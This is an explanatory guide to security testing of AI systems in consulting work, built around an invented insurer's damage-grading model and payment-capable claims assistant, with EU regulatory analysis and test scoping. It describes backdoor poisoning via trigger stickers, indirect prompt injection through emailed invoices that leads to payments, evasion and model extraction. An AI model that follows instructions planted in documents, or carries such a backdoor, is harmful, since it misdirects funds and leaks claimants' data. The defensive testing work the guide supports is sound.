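# Security testing and adversarial robustness of AI systems in consulting projects

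## What is tested, and how can an AI system be attacked?

Security testing of an AI system means attacking it, with its owner's permission, to find out what a hostile outsider or a dishonest user could make it do. Part of the work is ordinary software security, because AI systems have servers, logins and bugs like any other program. The rest deals with weaknesses that come from machine learning itself. A model learns its behaviour from data, so somebody who can alter its training data or its inputs can change its output without breaking into anything. Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by NIST, the US standards institute, as AI 100-2 E2025, defines the field's vocabulary.

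Consulting firms encounter these attacks when they build AI systems, connect them to a client's other software, advise on them or test them. The client then runs the resulting system.

The example throughout is an invented client, a motor insurer with two AI components. The first is an image model that grades car damage from photos customers upload, and the grade sets the repair estimate. The insurer trained this model on photos from its own past claims, using the grades that human assessors had given them. The second is an assistant that runs on a language model rented from an outside vendor. It reads emails, letters and attachments about claims, looks up policy terms and earlier correspondence in a document store, answers questions from claims staff, and can issue small payments without a person's approval.

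### The parts of a system

Three kinds of system are common in client work. The damage grader is a predictive model, which sorts or scores its inputs. Such a model learns from labelled examples in the training stage and handles new inputs in the deployment stage. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that predictive models still made up most industrial applications.

In a language-model application with retrieval, software combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question and documents fetched from a store into one long text for each request, and the model continues that text. Instructions and data therefore reach the model through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these applications' security problems to this shared channel, and compare it to the decades-old flaw behind SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web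 form as a command.

An agent adds tools and a loop in which a program prompts the model, turns its output into an action such as a database query or a payment, and puts the result into the next prompt. An attacker who plants text in one result can therefore steer the next action. The insurer's assistant is both a retrieval application and an agent.

| Part | Damage grader | Claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
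| Data | Past claim photos with assessors' grades | The vendor's training text, which the insurer never sees |
| Model | Image classifier that the insurer owns | Rented language model |
| Prompts | None | System prompt, plus the text assembled for each request |
| Document store | None | Policy terms, earlier correspondence |
| Tools | None | Payment system, claims database |
| Interfaces | Photo upload in the customer app | Claims inbox, chat window for staff |
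| Hosting | The insurer's cloud account | The vendor's servers for the model, the insurer's cloud for the rest |

Testers often divide a system more finely than this. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, an online guide, divides a retrieval system into five layers: taking in documents, indexing them, retrieving them, assembling the prompt and generating the output. For agents, it lists the model's reasoning, tool execution, the infrastructure, and the messages agents send one another.

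More than one organisation owns the items in the table's right-hand column, which is typical. In generative AI, more than in predictive AI, different organisations collect the data, train the model and build the application. A weakness in the vendor's model can affect every client that rents it. The insurer adds further risks by connecting the model to a document store and letting it make payments.

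### The attack classes

Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks on predictive models into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks.

**Evasion** uses manipulated inputs against a model already in operation. For example, a claimant might alter a photo slightly so that the model grades a scratched door as crushed, while a person still sees a scratch. Much of the research concerns changes too small for the eye to see, but attacks also work on physical objects. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers, and face recognition with printed spectacle frames. Criminals tend to use cruder methods. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 manipulated inputs, made by cropping, masking and blurring. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its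 checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. That figure includes failed attempts, so it is little guide to how many succeeded. The insurer can expect a similar mixture, with far more cropped photos than ones with computed alterations.

**Poisoning** is tampering with data that a model learns from or retrieves. It can degrade the whole model, change the output for a few chosen inputs, or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. For example, a dishonest garage could put the same sticker in the windscreen of every badly damaged car it photographs. The assessors grade those photos correctly, the insurer retrains its model on them, and the model may learn to treat the sticker as a sign of heavy damage. The garage can then put the sticker on a lightly damaged car to try to raise its damage grade. Attacks like this one, in which the attacker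 doesn't change any labels, usually need more poisoned examples.

Poisoning is hard to carry out because the attacker needs some control over training. The documented cases mostly involve systems that kept learning from whatever data they received. Microsoft took down its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than 24 hours of talking with users, and spammers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. An insurer that retrains a model on incoming claims faces the same risk, but at a slower pace. The insurer's document store is easier to reach, because a claimant's letter may end up there without any retraining. Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" mainly for attacks on the training stage and list tampering with a document store as a technique of indirect prompt injection.

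**Privacy attacks** extract information about the training data or the model. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a given record was in the training set; for the damage grader, that could reveal that a particular person once made a claim. In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to build a model that behaves much like the original. Attackers often study this copy to prepare evasion attacks on the original. The claims assistant may leak data more directly, because its prompt contains other people's correspondence while it works and the right request may make it reveal that text.

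**Misuse** is an attacker's goal, while evasion and poisoning are methods of attack. Vassilev and colleagues recognise three goals for attacks on any AI system: making it unavailable, making it produce the attacker's chosen output (an integrity violation), and extracting private information. For generative AI they add a fourth, getting round the owner's restrictions on how the system is used. A staff member who gets the claims assistant to write fake garage invoices, against its instructions, has misused it, even if no payment is misdirected and no data leaks.

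Many attacks on language models use prompt injection, which is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives in a document, email or web page. Attackers can use it for several goals. For example, an email to the claims inbox might tell the model to approve a payment, which violates integrity, or to forward a file, which violates privacy. The claims handler who opened the case may suffer for the attack despite having done nothing wrong.

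### What the attacker knows

The difficulty of an attack depends on how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the internals and uses the same interface as ordinary users. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

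An attacker with full access to the model can use optimisation to manipulate a photo. The attacker calculates how a small change in each pixel affects the model's grade, then adjusts the pixels accordingly, within a limit on the total change.

An attacker who can only query the system submits variants of an input and observes the results, which is faster if the system returns confidence scores with its decisions. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A thousand attempts might take an afternoon if the insurer's app shows a provisional grade before the customer files a claim, but the attacker would have to file a thousand claims if the app requires one for every photo.

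An attacker with no access to the target model can train a substitute for the same task, attack the substitute with full knowledge of it, and try the result on the target. Some published methods require no queries to the target before the attack. These attacks can succeed because different models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between categories. In one demonstration, researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection by training a substitute model and applying what they learned from it to the real system.

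Testers run white-box attacks, which use the model's parameters, because these come closest to the worst case, even though few people who cheat insurers will have the parameters of the damage grader. The same reasoning applies to testing defences with adaptive attacks, whose designers know the defence they have to beat. If the attacker does not know the defence, the test partly measures how well the insurer keeps it secret.

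An attacker's knowledge of a system is also separate from their control over it. A claimant knows nothing about the damage grader but decides what is in the photo, and a data clerk may know just as little yet be able to change the training labels. A threat model, which states who might attack and with what means, has to record both knowledge and control.

### Chance errors and opponents

A model can do well on ordinary inputs and still fail against an attacker. Accuracy on a test set is an average over inputs that nobody chose to cause a mistake. In a set of photos, for example, some have glare or rain on the lens, and the model gets some of these wrong. Vassilev and colleagues contrast this average-case performance with robustness, which they describe as worst-case performance, and they exclude failures without an attacker from their taxonomy.

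Suppose the damage grader misgrades two photos in a hundred. With honest customers, some of those grades are too high and some too low, and the insurer can budget for the errors. But a fraudster who discovers one kind of photo that the model always grades too high will send that kind every time. The model then misgrades all of the fraudster's photos, while its error rate on the test set is still 2%. The photos need not look suspicious, since a careless customer could take the same blurred picture by accident.

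AI systems tuned only for accuracy tend to be less robust to attack, and training for robustness often reduces accuracy somewhat, so a client may have to choose how much of one to give up for the other.

OWASP AI Exchange separates model performance validation from AI security testing. Validation checks the model against its acceptance criteria on intended inputs, while security testing simulates attacks. A drop in performance during validation can also reveal that someone has poisoned the model. But validation will probably miss a backdoor, because ordinary test photos do not contain its trigger.

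### Penetration tests and red teaming

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to find and exploit as many weaknesses as possible in a defined system. NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* describes assessors trying to circumvent or defeat a system's security features, "typically working under specific constraints". Red teaming starts from a goal. NIST's entry for *red team exercise* describes an exercise that reflects real-world conditions and simulates an attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. NIST's control catalogue, as reproduced on the website ATO Pathways, includes deception by email, by telephone and in person among red teaming methods.

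For the insurer, a penetration test would list vulnerabilities in the claims inbox, the document store and the payment interface, including those no thief would bother to exploit. A red team would try to get one false claim paid, and might phone a claims handler as part of the attempt.

The term "red teaming" is used more broadly for AI systems. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues defines it as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, including undesirable behaviour and potential misuse. This definition also covers attempts to provoke a chatbot into giving offensive answers. A client who buys "AI red teaming" should therefore ask which kind of testing it is getting.

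Testing AI models differs from testing conventional software because their output can vary between runs. A tester can still run the same attack fifty times and report how often it worked, and OWASP AI Exchange asks for such rates instead of a single pass or fail. Some models also vary little, and an image classifier will usually give the same photo the same grade. The trade outlet SC Media therefore overstates the difference when it argues that varying output makes reproducible exploits impossible under standard penetration-testing methods.

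### The consulting firm's four roles

The weaknesses a firm can find and repair depend on what the client hired it to do. Whether the firm is legally a provider or a deployer is a separate question.

A builder trains the model or writes the application, so it can see and change the training data, parameters, prompts and code. If someone has poisoned the damage grader, the builder can remove the bad photos and retrain it. The builder can also run white-box attacks from the first day, but it is then testing its own work.

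An integrator connects a model that somebody else made to the client's systems. On the claims assistant, it could see and tighten the system prompt, the document store and the permissions of the payment tool, but it would not see the vendor's training data or parameters. If the model itself is easy to mislead, the integrator can do little more than limit the damage or change vendors.

An adviser works from documents, interviews and other people's test results. It changes nothing directly, and its judgement is limited by the quality of the material the client provides.

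The contract determines what an independent tester can see, which may be anything from a customer login to everything the builder has. The tester reports weaknesses and leaves the repairs to others. STIG Viewer's *CA-8 (1) Independent Penetration Agent Or Team* page, a copy of a NIST control, requires such testers to be free of "any perceived or actual conflicts of interest" regarding the development, operation or management of the system. A firm that built the claims assistant fails that condition. Using a separate team from the same firm may remove the actual conflict, but the perceived one is harder to remove. Even an impartial tester cannot inspect the training data for poisoned photos with only a customer login.

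## Which security requirements apply to a client's AI system, and who must meet them?

No AI-specific law requires security testing for most of the AI systems that consulting firms build or test for clients. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will require it for systems the Act classes as high-risk, but not before December 2027. For other client systems, the contract sets how much AI security testing takes place, often by reference to a voluntary standard. General security laws also apply, but they do not mention manipulated photos or prompt injection.

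The insurer, which we can assume operates in the EU, belongs to this large group. Neither its damage grader nor its claims assistant is high-risk as described, but the assistant could become high-risk if its use changes.

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 15(4), a high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers can use measures such as backup systems and fail-safe plans to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The damage grader would have such a loop if it learned continuously from grades that it had suggested and assessors had approved with little scrutiny.

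Security researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to attack, but the Act covers attacks under cybersecurity, in Article 15(5). So a consultant who asks a client's lawyers about robustness may get an answer about faults and backups rather than attacks.

Article 15(5) requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), manipulated inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of these "where appropriate", but the article does not specify how resilient a system must be.

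Prompt injection is not on the list, but the general requirement should cover it, since an email that makes an assistant misdirect a payment alters the assistant's output. The requirement's wording fits a dishonest claims handler less well, because the insurer has authorised that person to use the system.

Article 9(8) requires the provider to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market or into service, and at suitable points during development. The tests must use metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. Under Article 9(6), testing must also ensure that the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 15. Read together, these articles call for security tests with numerical limits that the provider chooses.

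A probabilistic threshold limits how often something may happen. For example, a provider might allow a certain attack to succeed in at most 2% of attempts. Fifty failed attacks would not show that the system meets this limit, because a system with a true success rate of 5% would withstand fifty independent attempts about one time in thirteen. To rule out a rate above 2% with 95% confidence, the tester needs 149 independent attempts with no successes. The provider therefore has to set the number of attempts along with the threshold.

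### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system with a listed use is exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

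Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third-party conformity assessment of the product. The Annex I laws cover products such as medical devices and lifts.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for both groups:

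| Basis for high-risk status | Examples | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(2) and Annex III: listed uses | Screening job applicants, scoring creditworthiness, pricing life or health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 6(1) and Annex I: regulated products | Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device, a safety component of a lift | 2 August 2028 |

The general starting date had been 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by citing late standards, late guidance and national authorities that did not yet exist.

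If the provider lawfully put the first unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, later units of the same design carry no new obligations unless the design changes significantly after that date. Repairs that a firm recommends for an old high-risk system could therefore make it subject to the full requirements if they change the design enough.

The Omnibus also narrowed the product category. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must also specify where existing product laws protect people well enough to replace some of the Act's requirements. The requirements it may limit include those in Articles 9 and 15. AI in machinery moves to separate rules under the machinery regulation, so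 a client that makes industrial robots would find its security requirements there.

### Checking the insurer's two components

The damage grader is not high-risk. Annex III's insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, not motor insurance or claims handling. No other entry covers estimating repair costs, and the grader is not a safety component of the car it photographs.

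The claims assistant isn't high-risk under the Act either. Its power to issue payments makes it worth attacking, but the Act does not classify systems by how much money an attacker could steal. Consulting firms should explain this difference between legal risk and security risk to clients, because a client who hears "not high-risk" may conclude that the system needs little testing.

The classification could change without anyone altering the code. If managers used the assistant's records to evaluate claims handlers, the system would fall under the employment area of Annex III. If the insurer began selling health cover and used the assistant to help set premiums, the system would fall under the essential services area. The file for each system should record its intended purpose and who may change that purpose.

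Some lighter duties apply. Under the amended Article 4, providers and deployers must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that the transparency rules in Article 50 kept their date of 2 August 2026. Those rules cover matters such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and do not require a security test.

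The vendor of the rented language model may also have a duty to test it. Article 55 requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones. That testing concerns the model and its risks to society at large, so the insurer cannot learn from it whether a claimant's letter can trigger a payment through the insurer's own tools.

### How the duties fall on providers, deployers and consulting firms

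The provider of a high-risk system must meet most of the requirements, including the tests under Article 9 and the resilience required by Article 15. Article 2, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers providers outside the EU that place systems on the EU market.

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and representative for the system's purpose. If it discovers a serious incident, it must inform the provider and the authorities. Article 26 does not require the deployer to test the system by attacking it before use.

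An organisation can be both provider and deployer, as the insurer is for the damage grader, which it trained and uses under its own name. The insurer would usually be the provider of the claims assistant too, even if a consulting firm wrote all the code, because the definition of a provider includes a company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. The language-model vendor is the provider of the model inside the assistant.

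Article 25(1) can turn a deployer, or any third party, into the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- it substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Mills combines these situations in a single warning about rebranding, modifying or repurposing a system "into a high-risk use case". But the first two situations apply only to a system that is already high-risk, so rebranding an ordinary chatbot does not make anyone the provider of a high-risk system.

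For consulting firms, the outcome depends on the arrangement with the client:

| Arrangement for a high-risk system | Likely provider |
|---|---|
| The firm builds it to order, and the client puts it into service under the client's name | Client |
| The firm sells it as a product under the firm's name | Firm |
| The firm puts its brand on another company's system | Firm, although a contract may allocate the duties differently |
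| The firm substantially modifies a system the client already uses | Disputable: the firm did the work, but perhaps on the client's orders and for the client's purposes |
| The client turns a general-purpose assistant to a high-risk use | Client |
| The firm only tests the system | The existing provider |

Article 25(1) expressly preserves contracts that allocate duties differently when someone rebrands a system, but it has no such wording for substantial modification. A firm that plans to retrain a client's high-risk model therefore cannot assume that a clause in its terms of business will keep it from becoming the provider.

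When the provider changes, the initial provider has to help the new one. Under the Omnibus, this help consists of adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including access for testing. But an initial provider that has clearly ruled out conversion to high-risk use doesn't have to provide any of this. If the insurer adapted a purchased assistant for health insurance pricing in breach of the seller's terms, it would take on the provider's duties and might lack the documents needed to meet them.

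A firm that does not become the provider may still need a written agreement. Article 25(4), as the European Parliament and Council amended it, requires one between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies systems, models, tools, services, components or processes used or integrated in it. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. A firm that builds the retrieval component of a high-risk system clearly falls under this rule. An independent tester probably doesn't, since a test report is not part of the system, but its client will want similar terms. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless they supply general-purpose models.

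### The draft European standard, prEN 18282

Article 15 sets goals for a provider but does not specify how to meet them. The method is meant to come from *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, wrote the draft at the Commission's request to support Article 15(5).

The free preview includes the introduction, the scope and many of the definitions, but only the headings of the requirements in clauses 5 to 12. The full draft starts at €149.80, according to the German catalogue entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

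The draft deals only with AI-specific weaknesses and leaves servers, networks and ordinary software to other standards. It applies to high-risk systems, but organisations can also use it for other systems, so the insurer could adopt it voluntarily. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks.

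The draft's definitions would affect the scope of a test. It defines an adversarial example as containing a "small perturbation" compared with a typical input. That covers a photo with computed changes to its pixels, but not one that a claimant has cropped to hide the undamaged half of a car. The broader definition of model evasion would cover the cropped photo. A contract that requires testing against "adversarial examples as defined in prEN 18282" could therefore exclude the cruder fraud that the insurer is more likely to encounter.

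The draft defines data poisoning more broadly than the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. Its definition includes tampering with data used in retrieval, so a false document in the assistant's store counts as poisoning. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which the AI Act does not name.

The headings set out the work in order. In clause 6, the provider determines the system's operational context, assets and deployment conditions. Clause 7 covers vulnerabilities, clause 8 covers threats and clause 9 covers the relevant risks. Clause 10 covers the choice of measures, and most of its subclauses follow the sequence from Article 15(5): prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Testing and documentation come last, in clauses 11 and 12.

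For the damage grader, the chain might start with garages sending photos that later become training data (circumstance), which the insurer uses for retraining without checking where they came from (vulnerability). A garage could plant a backdoor (threat), which could inflate repair payments for months (risk). The insurer could record the origin of every training photo and limit how many any one garage contributes (measures).

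Clause 11 runs to only about three pages. Its headings cover:

- life-cycle triggers, presumably the events after which a system needs testing, which in practice include retraining and changes of model;
- resistance to poisoning;
- adversarial testing, with separate headings for choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating assumptions about what the attacker knows;
- confidentiality testing and attempts to exploit the model or algorithm;
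- composite and red-team testing;
- acceptance criteria.

The heading on attacker knowledge is useful because results from a white-box attack and from an attack through a customer login are not comparable. How strict the clause is depends on its text, since the heading "Acceptance criteria" could cover either actual limits or an instruction for the provider to choose them. The introduction's reference to proportionate measures makes the second more likely. According to the scope, though, there are "objective criteria" for judging whether a solution is adequate.

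Clause 10 covers generative models under a single heading, with no subheadings and at most about a page of text, while data poisoning gets about two pages and five subheadings. The draft may therefore be less useful for testing the claims assistant than for testing the damage grader.

#### Status of the draft

The draft is not yet a European Standard. According to the CEN and CENELEC catalogue, it was submitted to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, is forecast for publication on 12 January 2027 and is not harmonised. The German comment period closed on 15 July, according to DIN. Luxembourg's list, Portail Qualité's *fiche technique ai act standards*, still shows the draft as under development and EN 18286, on quality management, as finished. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* records that EN 18286 was the first standard made for the Act.

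A draft normally goes to a formal vote after the enquiry, and the Lithuanian project page, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists that stage. But CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up the AI standards. If the enquiry result is positive and the vote is skipped, they will address comments in the next version. The published standard could then differ little from the May 2026 draft, which makes this draft a better guide than most, but known faults may also survive into the first edition.

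Publication of a standard does not by itself give a provider a legal advantage. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission will first check whether each standard matches the Act and, if it does, cite it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard can then benefit from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The process has also been criticized for its secrecy. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about how standards bodies develop these standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

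### ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK Code

Clients who want a finished standard now can use EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI. It began as the voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which the UK government published in January 2025. ETSI developed the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223. EN 304 223 builds on that specification and passed a vote of national standards organisations, as SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports.

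The standard has 13 principles, which follow a system through five phases:

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | Raise awareness of threats; design for security; assess threats and manage risks; keep humans responsible |
| Development | Identify and protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test and evaluate |
| Deployment | Inform users and other affected people |
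| Maintenance | Supply updates and patches; monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models properly |

The ninth principle covers testing. Developers must assess the security of every model, application or system before release, and system operators must test before deployment with the developers' support. The principle recommends independent testers with skills relevant to the AI system. Developers should pass on their findings and check whether outputs allow users to reconstruct hidden parts of the model or its training data. Under the maintenance principles, a major update counts as a new version and needs new security tests.

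These roles differ from the AI Act's. Under the ETSI standard, a consulting firm that builds or adapts the claims assistant is a developer, even where the insurer is the provider under the Act. The insurer is the system operator. A contract that adopts EN 304 223 therefore gives both of them testing duties, which the AI Act would not do for this system.

The standard is less specific about the tests. It does not set a maximum attack success rate for the assistant or the number of attempts a tester should make, so two firms could both claim to follow it after doing very different amounts of work. ETSI has planned a companion specification for conformity assessment, which would give assessors a common way to check such claims. Until that is published, a client that relies on the standard should ask for the test evidence as well as the statement of compliance.

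Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, a consultancy's summary, calls the standard a "harmonized framework", which readers could easily mistake for the legal term. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards under the AI Act, and following EN 304 223 does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with Article 15. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* describes it more exactly as a set of baseline requirements for use within and beyond Europe.

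### Security laws that apply whether or not software uses AI

**The Cyber Resilience Act**, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software products sold or otherwise supplied in the EU. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, including that manufacturers must test their products' security effectively and regularly. The first supporting standard came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

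This law would not apply to internal software that only the insurer's staff use. It could apply to the insurer's customer app, because supplying an app free of charge in the course of business can count as placing a product on the market. The law also covers remote processing that the app needs for its functions, so it may well cover the damage grader, which runs behind the photo upload. This is a question for the insurer's lawyers, but the firm building the app should raise it early.

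Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act. One condition is that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so the provider must still address poisoning and manipulated inputs.

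**DORA**, Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, is the EU's law on digital resilience in finance and has applied since January 2025. It is the most demanding law in this section for the insurer. All but the smallest insurers must run a testing programme and, at least once a year, test all systems that support critical or important functions. Paying claims is very likely such a function. The tests can include vulnerability scans, source code reviews and penetration tests. The testers must be independent but may be employees.

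Supervisors also require selected financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. A red team uses intelligence about real attackers to test live systems, with an active phase of at least twelve weeks. DORA does not require the team to try prompt injection, but a realistic attacker would consider it if the assistant can issue payments, so leaving it out would need a good reason. Outside suppliers that support critical functions must agree by contract to cooperate in these tests. This requirement can affect both the language-model vendor and a consulting firm that operates the assistant.

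Claims correspondence contains a lot of personal data, so data protection law adds a modest duty. Article 32 of the GDPR calls for regular testing of security measures, as appropriate to the risk.

### NIST's overlays and Cyber AI Profile

NIST is adapting two of its general security documents to AI. One is its catalogue of security controls, which includes the penetration-testing control CA-8. In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper on AI overlays, which select and adjust controls from the catalogue for a particular kind of system. The planned overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The insurer would need the predictive AI overlay for its damage grader and the generative AI and single-agent overlays for its assistant.

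The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST issued a preliminary draft in December 2025 that covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first applies directly to testing the client's own system. Both documents are voluntary for private companies, and American clients often prefer them because their security teams already work with the underlying catalogue and framework.

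### What the insurer should put in its contract

DORA requires the insurer to test its claims systems, but it does not specify whether the tests must cover attacks that use stickers in windscreens or instructions hidden in letters. If the insurer wants these attacks tested, it has to name them when it buys the testing.

EN 304 223 is the better basis for the contract at present, because it is final and gives the developer and the operator separate duties. The headings of prEN 18282 are useful as a checklist of attack types. If the contract cites the draft, it should specify the May 2026 version, since the text may change and the cover page prohibits calling it a European Standard. The contract also needs numerical acceptance criteria in its statement of work. Article 9(8), which requires thresholds to be set before testing, is a sensible model for these even though it does not bind the insurer,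 because a threshold chosen after the results are in will tend to be one that the system has passed.

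## How is a test scoped and authorised?

Before testing starts, the client and the tester agree which attacks to try, what the tester may access, and what result counts as a pass. They also need permission from the companies whose servers and models the test will use. Most of this goes into the statement of work, the part of the contract that describes the job. Most of the choices in it follow from the threat model.

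### Building the threat model

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to consider assets before attacks. It warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets, such as the correctness of a system's output. The insurer's assets include the money the assistant can pay out (suppose up to €500 per payment), the accuracy of the damage grades, the claimants' correspondence, and the photos that will train the next version of the grader.

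The team then traces how outside data reaches each model. The trace has to cover the system as it runs today, which may differ from the design documents. The documents might say that a claims handler screens every letter before the assistant reads it, when staff switched that step off during a busy month. Claims staff should therefore take part, along with the insurer's fraud investigators, who know what customers already try.

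The claims inbox and the photo upload are obvious entry points. A free-text field in the claims database is easier to miss because a customer may have filled it in months ago, and the assistant reads it as part of the claim record. Ordinary software flaws also belong on the list because they can be entry points for attacks on the model, as *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) points out. If the upload service let a customer save a file in the wrong folder, the file could end up in the document store, where the assistant might mistake it for policy terms.

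Once the team has written its own list, published lists help it find gaps. SecureFlag's *Threat Modeling AI Across LLMs and Autonomous Agents* (2026) recommends a one-page threat model from OWASP AI Exchange for beginners, and describes MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' tactics against machine learning. For the insurer, such a list might add model extraction, which few claims managers would think of.

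### Ranking the threats

TechTarget's guide to AI threat modelling has teams identify the most likely attacks and the most damaging ones. Many teams score likelihood and impact, then multiply the two. Microsoft argues that this fails for very large systems, where a one-in-a-million fault can occur thousands of times a day. It recommends setting priority by impact alone and using likelihood to shape the response.

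The insurer is much smaller. If it receives 500 letters a day, a one-in-a-million fault will turn up about once in five and a half years. But Microsoft's advice still suits it, because an attacker who finds a rare fault will repeat it. The insurer can rank each threat by what it would cost if the attack worked and nobody noticed for three months. It can then use likelihood to help decide how much testing each threat gets.

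| Attacker and entry point | Harm | Impact over three months | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can email the claims inbox | Assistant makes repeated €500 payments to the attacker | Severe | High |
| Anyone who can email the claims inbox | Assistant sends out other claimants' letters | Severe | Medium |
| Outsider who finds an ordinary software flaw | Control over files and records that the models read | Severe | Medium |
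| Claimant who alters a photo | Inflated repair estimate | Moderate | High |
| Garage whose photos enter the training data | Backdoor that inflates that garage's estimates | Moderate | Low |
| Claims handler using the chat window | Fake invoices | Moderate | Low |
| Competitor who queries the grader | Copy of the model | Minor | Low |

Without a daily limit, a script that gets 50 emails through over a weekend would take €25,000, even though each payment is only €500.

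Microsoft also recommends setting "never do" boundaries. Two for the assistant might be that it never pays an account not already listed in the claim and never sends one claimant's documents to another. Both can go into the acceptance criteria almost unchanged.

### From threats to test cases and a budget

A test case states where the attacker starts, what the tester does in the attacker's place, and what evidence would show success. In a test case for the threat "prompt injection through the inbox", the tester might email a PDF repair invoice containing an instruction, and a handler would then ask the assistant to summarise the claim. The attack succeeds if the payment log shows a transfer to the tester's account.

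Borderline results also need a decision in advance, such as whether an attack has succeeded if the assistant drafts the payment and then asks the handler to confirm it. Scale AI, which tests agents for clients, deals with this by writing a list of harms at the start of each project. The list usually has around 15 categories, with examples of safe, bad and borderline output for each, according to IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*. Scale AI then tests the agent with automated prompts, followed by human testers.

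A budget of 30 tester days for the insurer might look like this:

| Work | Days | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in an email or attachment triggers a payment | 7 | 20 wordings × 30 runs, then the 5 strongest × 299 runs |
| Instruction makes the assistant disclose other claimants' letters | 4 | 20 wordings × 30 runs |
| Software flaws in the upload service, inbox and database | 4 | Conventional tools |
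| Altered photo raises the damage grade | 5 | 200 photos × up to 1,000 queries |
| Marked photos in the training data plant a backdoor | 3 | 2 retraining runs |
| Handler obtains fake invoices | 2 | 10 wordings × 30 runs |
| Setup, checks of the test environment, report | 5 | |

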